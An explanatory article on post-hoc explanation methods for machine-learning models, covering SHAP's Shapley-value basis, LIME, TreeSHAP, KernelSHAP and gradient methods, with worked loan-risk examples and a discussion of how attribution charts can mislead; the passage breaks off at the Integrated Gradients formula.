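# Post-hoc explanation methods such as SHAP and the DARPA Explainable AI programme: what they explain and where they mislead

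## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what is it asked to show?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output, produced by a separate procedure after the model has been trained. Developers use such procedures when a model is too large or complex for anyone to read directly. The two best-known, SHAP and LIME, each return a list of the model's inputs with a number beside each input. They belong to the field of explainable AI (XAI), which is also the name of a research programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2017 to 2021.

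Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The model takes a few dozen facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debt and late payments, and estimates the probability that the applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20%. It refuses an applicant whose estimate is 31%, and the applicant asks why.

In one sense the bank already has the full answer, because the model is a fixed calculation and the bank could print all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. A large neural network has millions of them. Training adjusted them all together, in small steps, to reduce the error on past loans, and nothing in that process gives a single parameter a meaning such as "penalty for late payments". The effect of each parameter depends on the others. The printout would be exact, but neither the applicant nor the engineer who built the model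 could tell from it why the figure was 31% and not 12%.

An interpretable model, in the sense used here, is simple enough that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time, a criterion Lipton (2016) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A points table with eight entries qualifies, and so does a short list of rules. Such a model needs no second procedure to explain it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The type of model alone does not determine whether it is interpretable, because an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton notes that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trained its credit models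 with logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs, converted into a probability) and cited interpretability as a motive.

### Scores for inputs

Each input to a model is called a feature. Income is a feature in the bank's model, and in other models a feature might be a pixel or a word. An attribution is a number that represents one feature's share in one output. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's model gives past applicants an average risk of 12% and the refused applicant a risk of 31%. An attribution method might divide the difference of 19 percentage points as follows: late payments +11, debt ratio +7, short credit history +4, income −3. A bar chart of these four numbers is what most people now picture when they hear of an "explanation" of a model.

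Attribution is only one form of explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the term only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features. The bank could instead show the applicant similar past cases, or offer a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output ("with a debt ratio under 30% the model would have approved the loan"). It could also train a second model to write a paragraph of reasons. All of these concern how the model behaved, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes them for that reason from work on how a model functions internally. According to Lipton, they are appealing in practice because a developer can interpret an opaque model after the fact without losing any accuracy.

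The applicant's chart is a local explanation, since it concerns one prediction. A global explanation concerns the whole model, for instance which features matter most across all applicants. SHAP's users commonly build one by averaging the sizes of each feature's local scores over many predictions. The two can differ considerably. For example, a record of bankruptcy may decide the outcome for the few applicants who have one, but rank near the bottom of the global chart because it hardly affects anyone else. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, uses local explanations because a complex model can often be described simply near one case, even if no simple description holds everywhere.

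### Three questions behind one bar chart

People use a chart like the applicant's to answer three different questions: which inputs moved this output away from some reference, what the model would do if an input changed, and what makes borrowers default. An attribution is an answer to the first question and can be badly wrong as an answer to the other two.

Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive attribution method compares the prediction with a reference, such as an input of all zeros, the population average or a sample of the training data. In the example, the reference was the average over all past applicants. If the bank compares her with approved applicants only, whose average risk might be 6%, the chart divides 25 points instead of 19. Her income, which counted slightly in her favour when she was compared with all past applicants, may now count against her, even though neither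 she nor the model has changed.

A feature can score zero on the chart even though the model uses it. Lundberg and Lee show that, in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average. Suppose such a model adds half a percentage point of risk for every point of debt ratio. An applicant with an average debt ratio gets a score of zero for it, though cutting that ratio by ten points would lower her predicted risk by five percentage points. Conversely, if a model applies a fixed penalty from the third late payment onwards, an applicant with six may see a long bar for late payments, even though clearing one or two would not lower her predicted risk. Lenders know the difference between explaining a decision and showing an applicant how to change it. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett,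 Turner and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the credit bureau Equifax, lists "Reasons for Denial" and "Routes for Score Improvements" separately in its subtitle.

Changing the model's output does not necessarily change the real outcome either. Lipton gives an example from credit scoring. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before. This raises her score without changing her ability to repay.

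SHAP's own documentation contains a longer warning of this kind. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, trained a model to predict who would renew, and applied SHAP. According to the scores, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. But they had written the simulation so that reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, running into one made renewal less likely, and a discount made it slightly more likely. The pattern came from how much each customer needed the product, a variable the model never received. Customers with a strong need reported more bugs and renewed more often, while sales staff gave their largest discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave.

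A finance department could use the model as it stood to forecast next year's revenue, since bug reports really did correlate with renewal. But the same chart would mislead a team that read it as advice on how to keep customers. The team would probably notice the error about bugs, because nobody would introduce them on purpose. The error about advertising is more worrying. Advertising ranked among the model's top three features but had no effect on renewal, and a company could easily spend money on it before discovering the mistake. Dillon and colleagues found that the scores tracked the causal effect well for one feature, the state of the economy. It was independent of the other features and of the hidden ones, which is rare outside experiments.

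Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, most of them from leading journals, and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Typical claims were that a feature "has a positive impact" on sales or satisfaction, or that one feature matters more than another. The team then ran simulations in which the true relationship was linear, and the scores often failed to match even its sign. For SHAP, part of this mismatch follows from how the score is defined. An applicant with less debt than average gets a negative score for debt, although more debt raises the risk. That score is correct, but a reader would be wrong to take its sign as the direction of the relationship.

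### Who asks which question

Developers usually want to know which inputs moved an output, because they are looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data would score well in testing but be useless in a clinic, and a developer who looked only at its predictions could miss the problem for a long time. A list of attributions would show the ID number near the top.

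A loan officer, or anyone else who must act on a model's output, has the broader concern of whether to follow it this time. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) lists the questions such a user would ask: why the system did this and not something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. A bar chart gives some information about the "why" but little about the rest. Managers who set policy tend to ask the causal question, as the retention team does in the subscription example, and so do scientists who train a model to learn about its subject. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) treats credit risk and biological discovery as two uses that call for different versions of SHAP.

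The person refused credit mostly wants to know what would have to change, though she may also suspect a mistake. McBurnett and colleagues report that credit explanations in the United States serve to tell consumers why a lender refused them, alert them to problematic data on their file and assess fair lending. Lipton argues that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it contains claims that could prove false and comes with a way to change the decision if they do. "Late payments: +11" partly meets this standard, since she can check whether she paid late but not whether the 11 is right.

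### Faithful and plausible

Whatever question a reader has, the explanation should at least describe the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that are easily confused. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how right it looks to a person.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and ten of the students said they trusted the classifier. They then added LIME's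 explanations, which highlighted the snow in a photograph of a husky misclassified as a wolf. After seeing these, three of the 27 students said they trusted the classifier, and the number who named snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The explanation correctly showed that the classifier relied on snow, which is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf. The researchers could be sure of this because they had built the fault in themselves. If the explanation had highlighted the animal's ears and muzzle instead, it would have looked sensible but been false, and the ten students who trusted the classifier would have had no reason to change their minds. A less experienced audience might also have seen the snow highlighted and blamed the explanation for the model's fault.

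Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Some methods are prone to producing such explanations. A text generator trained on human-written reasons will produce similar ones, with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the model. Whoever supplies the explanation may also prefer a plausible one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. A bank, for example, has an interest in refusals that nobody disputes. Lipton sees a human precedent in college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination.

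Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility, since anyone who could judge its faithfulness by looking at it would already understand the model. Lundberg and Lee blurred this distinction when they introduced SHAP by offering agreement with human intuition as a point in its favour, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite them among those who conflate the two properties. Jacovi and Goldberg also think demanding perfect faithfulness is a mistake. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and will fail on some input, so it is more useful to establish how faithful the explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

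### From printed rules to LIME and SHAP

Many early AI systems did not have this difficulty, because they worked by logical inference from rules that people had written by hand. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Those rules were the computation, so the list described what the program had actually done. But Gunning and Aha recall that summaries of such systems' inner workings often failed to give users the understanding they needed, and that the systems proved too brittle for real-world problems.

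Learned models performed better but had no such trace to print. A random forest combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and a deep neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. Interest grew sharply in the 2010s, as these models spread into lending, medicine and the courts.

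LIME appeared in 2016, the year DARPA published its call for proposals on explainable AI. It treats the model as a black box, varying the input, observing the output and fitting a simple model to the results near one case. Gunning and Aha cite it as an example of one of the three strategies DARPA had in mind. The programme began in May 2017 and aimed to help users understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. SHAP followed that year. Lundberg and Lee presented it as a framework that included six existing methods, among them LIME. Its scores are based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that three earlier methods had already applied to models.

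## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the inputs?

In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing money that a group of people earn together, when each would have earned a different amount alone or with only some of the others. SHAP uses this rule, now called the Shapley value, to divide a model's output among its features.

### Sharing a joint payoff

Game theorists describe such a situation with a set of n players and a function v, where v(S) is the payoff that a coalition S, or subset of the players, could earn on its own. The empty coalition earns nothing. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley describes a player's value as his "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The players join one at a time in a random order, and a player's value is the average change in the payoff when that player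 joins, taken over every possible order.

In one of Shapley's examples, a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. Suppose one trader has a left glove and two traders have a right glove each. The left glove's owner completes a pair unless he arrives first, so he adds a dollar in four of the six possible orders, and his value is about 67 cents. Each right glove's owner adds a dollar in only one order, when he arrives after the left glove's owner and before the other right glove's owner, so his value is about 17 cents. Under pure competition right gloves would sell for nothing, because there are too many of them, but their owners' Shapley values are above zero, which reflects their bargaining power.

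Written as a formula, the value of player i is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is i's marginal contribution, the change in payoff when i joins S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and all n players in n! orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. With three players, the fraction is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions in which one other player arrives before i, and 1/3 when i arrives last.

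The argument for averaging over orders is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, dummy player and additivity. Efficiency requires the players' values to add up to the payoff of the full group. Symmetry requires two players who contribute equally to every coalition to get equal values. The dummy player axiom gives zero to a dummy, or null, player, whose arrival never changes the payoff. Additivity requires that if the payoffs of two games with the same players are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of that player's values in the separate games. Shapley's original list had three axioms because his version of efficiency already covered null players (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

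Only one division satisfies these conditions, because any game is a sum of simple games, each worth a fixed (possibly negative) amount if all members of one particular group are present and nothing otherwise. In a simple game, everyone outside the group is a null player and gets zero. The members are interchangeable, so they share the amount equally. By additivity, each player's value in the original game is the sum of these shares.

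Additivity is harder to defend as fair than the other three axioms, and a sceptic might object to imposing it on every possible game when only one is of interest. Neyman (1989) weakened this objection in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*. He proved that the axioms determine a game's value even if they apply only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, which are the smaller games that subsets of its players could play.

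### A loan with three inputs

In a simple example of the arithmetic, a loan model estimates the probability of default from income (I), debt (D) and postcode (P). The table gives the model's output for an applicant with a low income and high debt, under each combination of known features.

| Known features | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| I | 0.50 |
| D | 0.40 |
| P | 0.30 |
| I, D | 0.80 |
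| I, P | 0.50 |
| D, P | 0.40 |
| I, D, P | 0.80 |

Three features can be added in six orders. In one of them, adding income raises the output from 0.30 to 0.50, adding debt then raises it to 0.80, and adding postcode leaves it unchanged.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debt adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, P | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| I, P, D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D, I, P | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
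| D, P, I | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| P, I, D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| P, D, I | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

These averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.50, which is the full prediction of 0.80 minus the 0.30 predicted when no inputs are known. The formula also gives 0.30 for income, by weighting the change income makes when added to each of the four coalitions that lack it: 1/3 × 0.20 with nothing else known, 1/6 × 0.40 with debt known, 1/6 × 0.20 with postcode known and 1/3 × 0.40 with both known.

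Income adds 0.20 by itself and debt adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both features are present. The Shapley value splits every joint effect equally, so income receives 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and debt receives 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. These scores don't show that there was an interaction. A second model with outputs of 0.60 for income alone, 0.50 for debt alone and 0.80 for both would have no interaction but the same scores. The two models differ when only one feature is known. If the applicant's debt were unknown, her estimated risk would be 0.50 in the original model and 0.60 in the second.

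Equal splitting can also hide that two features work against each other. In a user study, Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is +1, although the score would rise from 2 to 5 if either symptom went away. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk divided the credit for the score between the symptoms, and their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with rival methods. People may well find an equal split a natural way to divide credit, but it would badly mislead a doctor who wanted to know the effect of treating the cough.

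### From players to features

Shapley could take for granted what each group of players would earn without the others. Two glove traders can do business without the third, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so Lundberg and Lee had to define the output when, for example, only income is known. They define it as the model's expected output given the known features. This rule, called the value function, is a choice separate from Shapley's formula.

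In SHAP, the explanation is a small linear model, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ. Each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is left out, φ₀ is the expected output with no feature known, and the other φs are the features' scores. The scores must satisfy three properties. Local accuracy, also called efficiency, means that φ₀ and the scores add up to the prediction. Missingness means that any feature absent from the input, such as a word that does not occur in a text, gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as it did before, the feature's score must not fall.

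Some older ways of scoring features in decision trees lack consistency. Sarpong and Commey give the example of gain-based importance, which credits a feature with the improvement in fit at the points where the tree uses it. According to *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), the standard methods that follow a tree's decision path resemble a Shapley calculation that uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. If a tree tested income before debt, such a method would give income 0.20 and debt 0.30 in the loan example. For a tree that made identical predictions but tested debt first, it would give income 0.40 and debt 0.10.

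According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only one explanation of the form g has all three properties, and its scores are the Shapley values. They concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. But *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a University of Amsterdam bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), shows that the theorem is false as stated. Lundberg and Lee had left out symmetry because they believed that consistency implied it. Van Batenburg's counterexample is a rule that removes features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. If the order is income, debt, postcode, then in the loan example income gets 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, debt gets 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 and postcode gets 0. The rule has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties for every model because its order does not depend on the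 model. However, the order is arbitrary, and a feature's score depends on its place in it.

Adding symmetry back rules this out. Van Batenburg applies both symmetry and consistency only to the features present in the input, then proves the theorem in full by matching models to cooperative games and using a 1985 result of the game theorist Peyton Young. He also corrects the 2017 paper's formula, which gives the wrong weights when a feature is absent. In his example with two features present and one absent, the original formula's scores add up to 1, although the model's output is 2. These problems do not affect the Shapley values themselves, which satisfy symmetry.

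Even the corrected theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function. Two analysts who fill in missing features differently can get different scores for the same prediction, and both sets of scores will satisfy every property on the list. The theorem also assumes that an explanation should consist of one number per feature. In the loan example, that assumption forces 0.20 of joint effect into the separate scores of income and debt.

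Some models have several outputs, such as one that predicts both the chance of default and the size of the loss. Biccari and colleagues prove that any rule satisfying the four axioms must explain each output separately.

### The cost of an exact answer

Three features form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. Each additional feature doubles the number, so thirty features form 2³⁰ coalitions, or about 1.07 billion. Each coalition needs at least one run of the model, and usually many, because the model's output has to be averaged over possible values of the missing features. For a photograph of a guitar, van Batenburg estimates that calculating a single score exactly would take at least 300 years. An approximation for the whole image took about ten minutes.

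No one is likely to find a shortcut that works for every model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) cites a 1994 result by Deng and Papadimitriou that computing Shapley values is #P-hard in general. #P consists of counting problems, such as how many combinations of true and false satisfy a logical formula, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. All known methods take a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

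How hard it is to compute SHAP scores depends on both the model and the data. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that if the features are independent, computing the scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, so the number of coalitions is not what makes the calculation hard. A linear model's average output is easy to compute because it equals the output for average inputs, so its SHAP scores are easy to compute too. If the features are dependent, computing the scores is intractable under some distributions, even for linear regression. It is also #P-hard if the averages are taken over the empirical distribution, meaning the rows of the data set itself.

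Earlier complexity results dealt mostly with conditional SHAP, a variant that fills in missing features according to their correlations. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the analysis to other variants and finds that, for most combinations of model and data, the variants are either all tractable or all intractable, but in some cases one is strictly easier to compute than another. For neural networks with sigmoid units, a common building block, computing exact scores is at least NP-hard under the variants it examines.

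These results all concern computing exact scores in the worst case, so they do not rule out good estimates or fast exact methods for particular types of model.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the scores of any model from a sample of coalitions. It needs only the ability to run the model, and it works as follows:

1. Draw a sample from the 2ⁿ possible coalitions.
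2. For each coalition, keep the applicant's own values for the features in it, fill in the rest from background data (a set of reference examples), and average the model's outputs.
3. Give the coalition a weight according to its size s. The weight is (n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.
4. Choose the scores in g that come closest to the averaged outputs, by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors.

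The last step is an ordinary weighted linear regression, as in LIME. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to derive the weights that make its solution equal the Shapley values, whereas LIME's weights were chosen by judgement. The derived weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so in practice the program constrains g to equal the base value when no feature is present and the prediction when all are. Lundberg and Lee's proof handled the infinite weights with a limiting argument that had a missing step, and van Batenburg supplies a proof that avoids the limiting argument.

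The loan example has six coalitions besides the empty and full ones, each with a weight of 1/3. The best fit is again 0.30 for income, 0.20 for debt and 0 for postcode. It matches the model's output for postcode alone and for income with debt, but is 0.10 too high for each of the other four coalitions. This misfit comes from the interaction, which a sum of separate scores cannot represent. The misfit can be calculated from the regression, but the usual charts leave it out.

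When KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the coalitions, its scores vary from run to run. Lundberg and Lee measured this on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of 100, repeating the estimate 200 times at each sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the older method, which samples orders and estimates each score separately. It can still need a great many. For images of handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples. KernelSHAP constrains the scores to add up to the right total even when the sample is far too small, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

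### TreeSHAP

Sampling is unnecessary for decision trees, which reach an output through a series of tests on the features. A single small tree that uses income and debt but not postcode can produce all the figures in the loan example. It first tests whether the applicant's income is low. Two-thirds of the applicants in the training data had a higher income, and for them the tree ends in a leaf with a risk of 0.20. For the rest, it tests whether debt is high. Half of them had high debt and get a risk of 0.80, while the other half get 0.20.

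*Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) describes how to compute the output for one coalition. The procedure follows the applicant's own branch when a question is about a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it averages the two branches, weighted by the share of training data that went down each. If only debt is known, the applicant has a two-thirds chance of reaching the 0.20 leaf and a one-third chance of reaching the 0.80 leaf, so the output is 0.40. Repeating this for every coalition would still take exponential time.

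TreeSHAP gets the same result in one pass. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains that it sends all coalitions down the tree together and tracks the proportion that reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate tally for each coalition size because the Shapley weights depend on size. A step called EXTEND updates the tallies whenever the path reaches another feature. At the leaf, a step called UNWIND removes each feature in turn. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) says this is necessary because a coalition's weight depends on whether it includes the feature being considered.

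For the leaf with a risk of 0.80, knowing the applicant's income raises the proportion that continues toward it at the income question from 1/3 to 1, a gain of 2/3. At the debt question, the proportion is 1/2 if her debt is unknown and 1 if it is known, or 3/4 on average. The leaf therefore adds 0.80 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.40 to income's score. The other leaves' contributions are calculated in the same way.

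| Leaf | Risk | Adds to income's score | Adds to debt's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.80 | +0.40 | +0.27 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.20 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Higher income | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The tree also shows that much of a model's logic can be missing from its SHAP scores. Low income and high debt raise the risk only in combination, so an applicant with just one of them has a predicted risk of 0.20, the same as an applicant with neither. Income alone added 0.20 in the coalition table only because a low-income applicant whose debt is unknown has a 50% chance of high debt.

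Most tree models in use are ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many trees. Additivity lets the program explain each tree separately and combine the scores in the same way. The running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. For one tree with 256 leaves, a depth of eight and thirty features, visiting every leaf for every coalition would take about 275 billion steps, while TLD² is about 16,000. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the factor D² to D, which lowers the figure to about 2,000.

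TreeSHAP's scores are exact only for the value function it uses. That function can average by training proportions, as described above, or over a reference data set. Sarpong and Commey note that the two options give different scores whenever features are correlated.

There is no equally general exact method for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which computes scores for the small components of a network and passes them backwards from layer to layer. It is fast, but Sarpong and Commey regard it as a heuristic when the architecture is complex.

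### Reading the plots

A single-prediction plot starts at the base value and adds each score as a bar or arrow, up or down, until it reaches the prediction. For the loan applicant, income raises the output from 0.30 to 0.60, debt raises it to 0.80, and postcode has no visible bar. The two ends of the plot are real outputs of the model, but the 0.60 in the middle is not, since the output with only income known is 0.50. The bars are averages over all orders, so stacking them in a different order would change the intermediate figures but not the size of each bar.

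Readers also need to check a SHAP plot's units. For many tree-based classifiers, SHAP software explains the log-odds unless the user chooses otherwise. In the loan example, the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The base value is then the average of the model's log-odds over all applicants, so the applicant's plot would run from about −0.92 to about 1.39. A bar of 0.5 on that scale represents a change in probability that depends on where the bar starts, not a change of 50 percentage points.

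A summary plot puts many predictions on one chart. Each feature has a row, and each applicant has a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the applicant's score for that feature, and its colour usually shows whether the feature's value is high or low. If all the low-income dots lie to the right and all the higher-income dots to the left, low income goes with a higher predicted risk throughout the data.

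Interactions can show up here as dots of one colour spread over a range. In the loan tree, low income scores +0.30 for applicants with high debt but only +0.10 for applicants with low debt. The income row shows this spread but not its cause, and the analyst would have to recolour the dots by debt to find it. In the debt row, an applicant with a higher income and high debt gets +0.05 for debt, even though the tree doesn't use debt for anyone in her income group. The score is correct because it averages in the case where her income is unknown, and in that case her debt would matter. For tree models, SHAP software can also compute a separate score for each pair of features, which would show the joint effect of income and debt, but with thirty features there are 435 pairs to look through.

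The most condensed chart is the global one, which gives each feature a bar showing its mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of its scores. Suppose that half of the higher-income applicants also have high debt. The bars for the loan tree are then 0.13 for income and 0.10 for debt. The signs have to be dropped because each feature's positive and negative scores cancel exactly in this example, but dropping them also hides the direction of the feature's effect. Like the bar for a rare bankruptcy record, debt's bar also hides an uneven effect, since debt moves the estimate by 0.20 for every low-income applicant but by only 0.05 for everyone else. The chart doesn't show the interaction between income and debt, and neither did the individual scores.

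A long bar also doesn't mean that a feature makes the model more accurate, because the calculation uses the model's outputs without comparing them with what borrowers later did. If a model has fitted random noise in its training data, the noisy feature can have one of the longest bars on the chart while making predictions for new applicants worse.

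## How do LIME, gradient methods, heat maps and counterfactuals work?

SHAP is one of several widely used post-hoc methods, and the others can score the same prediction differently. A simple model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, illustrates this. The prediction to explain is the output of 6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, compared with an output of 0 at the baseline, or reference input, of (0, 0). SHAP gives each input a score of 3 because neither changes the baseline output on its own, so it splits their joint effect equally.

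### LIME

LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to a black-box model's outputs near one case. For a text classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. List the words in the text. (For a photograph, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words.)
2. Make copies of the text, deleting a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
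4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that estimates the recorded outputs from which words are present, using at most K words.

The weights of those K words are the explanation. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L + Ω(g), where:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a list with a one for each word it keeps and a zero for each word it lacks. L is the total squared error, with each copy weighted by its closeness πₓ(z). The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so the program picks the words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

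Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A positive weight for "Posting" means copies of this message with the word tend to get a higher atheism score than copies without it. The word could have a different weight in another message.

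The closeness of a copy is πₓ(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original. The kernel width, σ, sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance, and it can greatly change the scores. The product model has only four possible copies. Its output is 6 with both inputs kept, and 0 with either or both set to zero. If D² is the number of inputs set to zero and g includes a constant term, each input scores 5.9 with a kernel width of 0.5, 4.4 with a width of 1 and 3.1 with a width of 5. With a narrow kernel, the fit depends mostly on the effect of removing one input, which reduces the output from 6 to 0. With a wide kernel, the copy that lacks both inputs counts almost as much, and removing the second input doesn't reduce the output any further. The fit can also differ from the model's prediction for the original input. At a width of 5, g gives about 4.6 instead of 6.

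Even the direction of an effect can depend on this choice. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fitted straight lines to a curve with a single input, each centred on the same point. Whether the line sloped up or down depended on how wide a range they fitted. They compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but the road may double back on a longer one, so the best answer depends on how far the driver wants to go.

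Random sampling adds another source of variation. A review with 50 different words has 2⁵⁰ possible copies, more than a quadrillion, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples per explanation in their experiments. They describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A user can check how much an explanation varies by running LIME again with different random copies, although one explanation for a large image network took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes.

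In another test, on classifiers that used no more than ten words for any prediction, LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in a simple model, but the test did not check whether the weights were the right size. LIME cannot explain some behaviour at all. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", removing patches one after another will not reveal the rule, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

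### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Training a neural network already requires gradients, so standard software can compute them for every input in a single backward pass. Researchers were using gradients to explain classifiers by 2010. In 2013 they began to draw saliency maps, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel of a photograph. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes such a map as a linear approximation. Near a given image I, the score for a class is roughly w·I + b, where w is the gradient. A slight change to a bright pixel would therefore alter the score a lot.

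At (2, 3), the product model's gradient is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, because the effect of changing each input depends on the value of the other. These gradients are rates of change and do not divide the output between the inputs. To get contributions, each gradient is often multiplied by the value of its input. In a linear model, these contributions add up to the output, apart from any constant. In the product model, they are 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the actual output. The output would fall by 6 if either input alone fell to zero, so each contribution is correct in that sense, but adding them counts the same 6 twice.

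Gradients can also miss an effect entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives the input no credit, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. It moves along a straight line between the two, averages each input's gradient over the line, and multiplies that average by the total change in the input:

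IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

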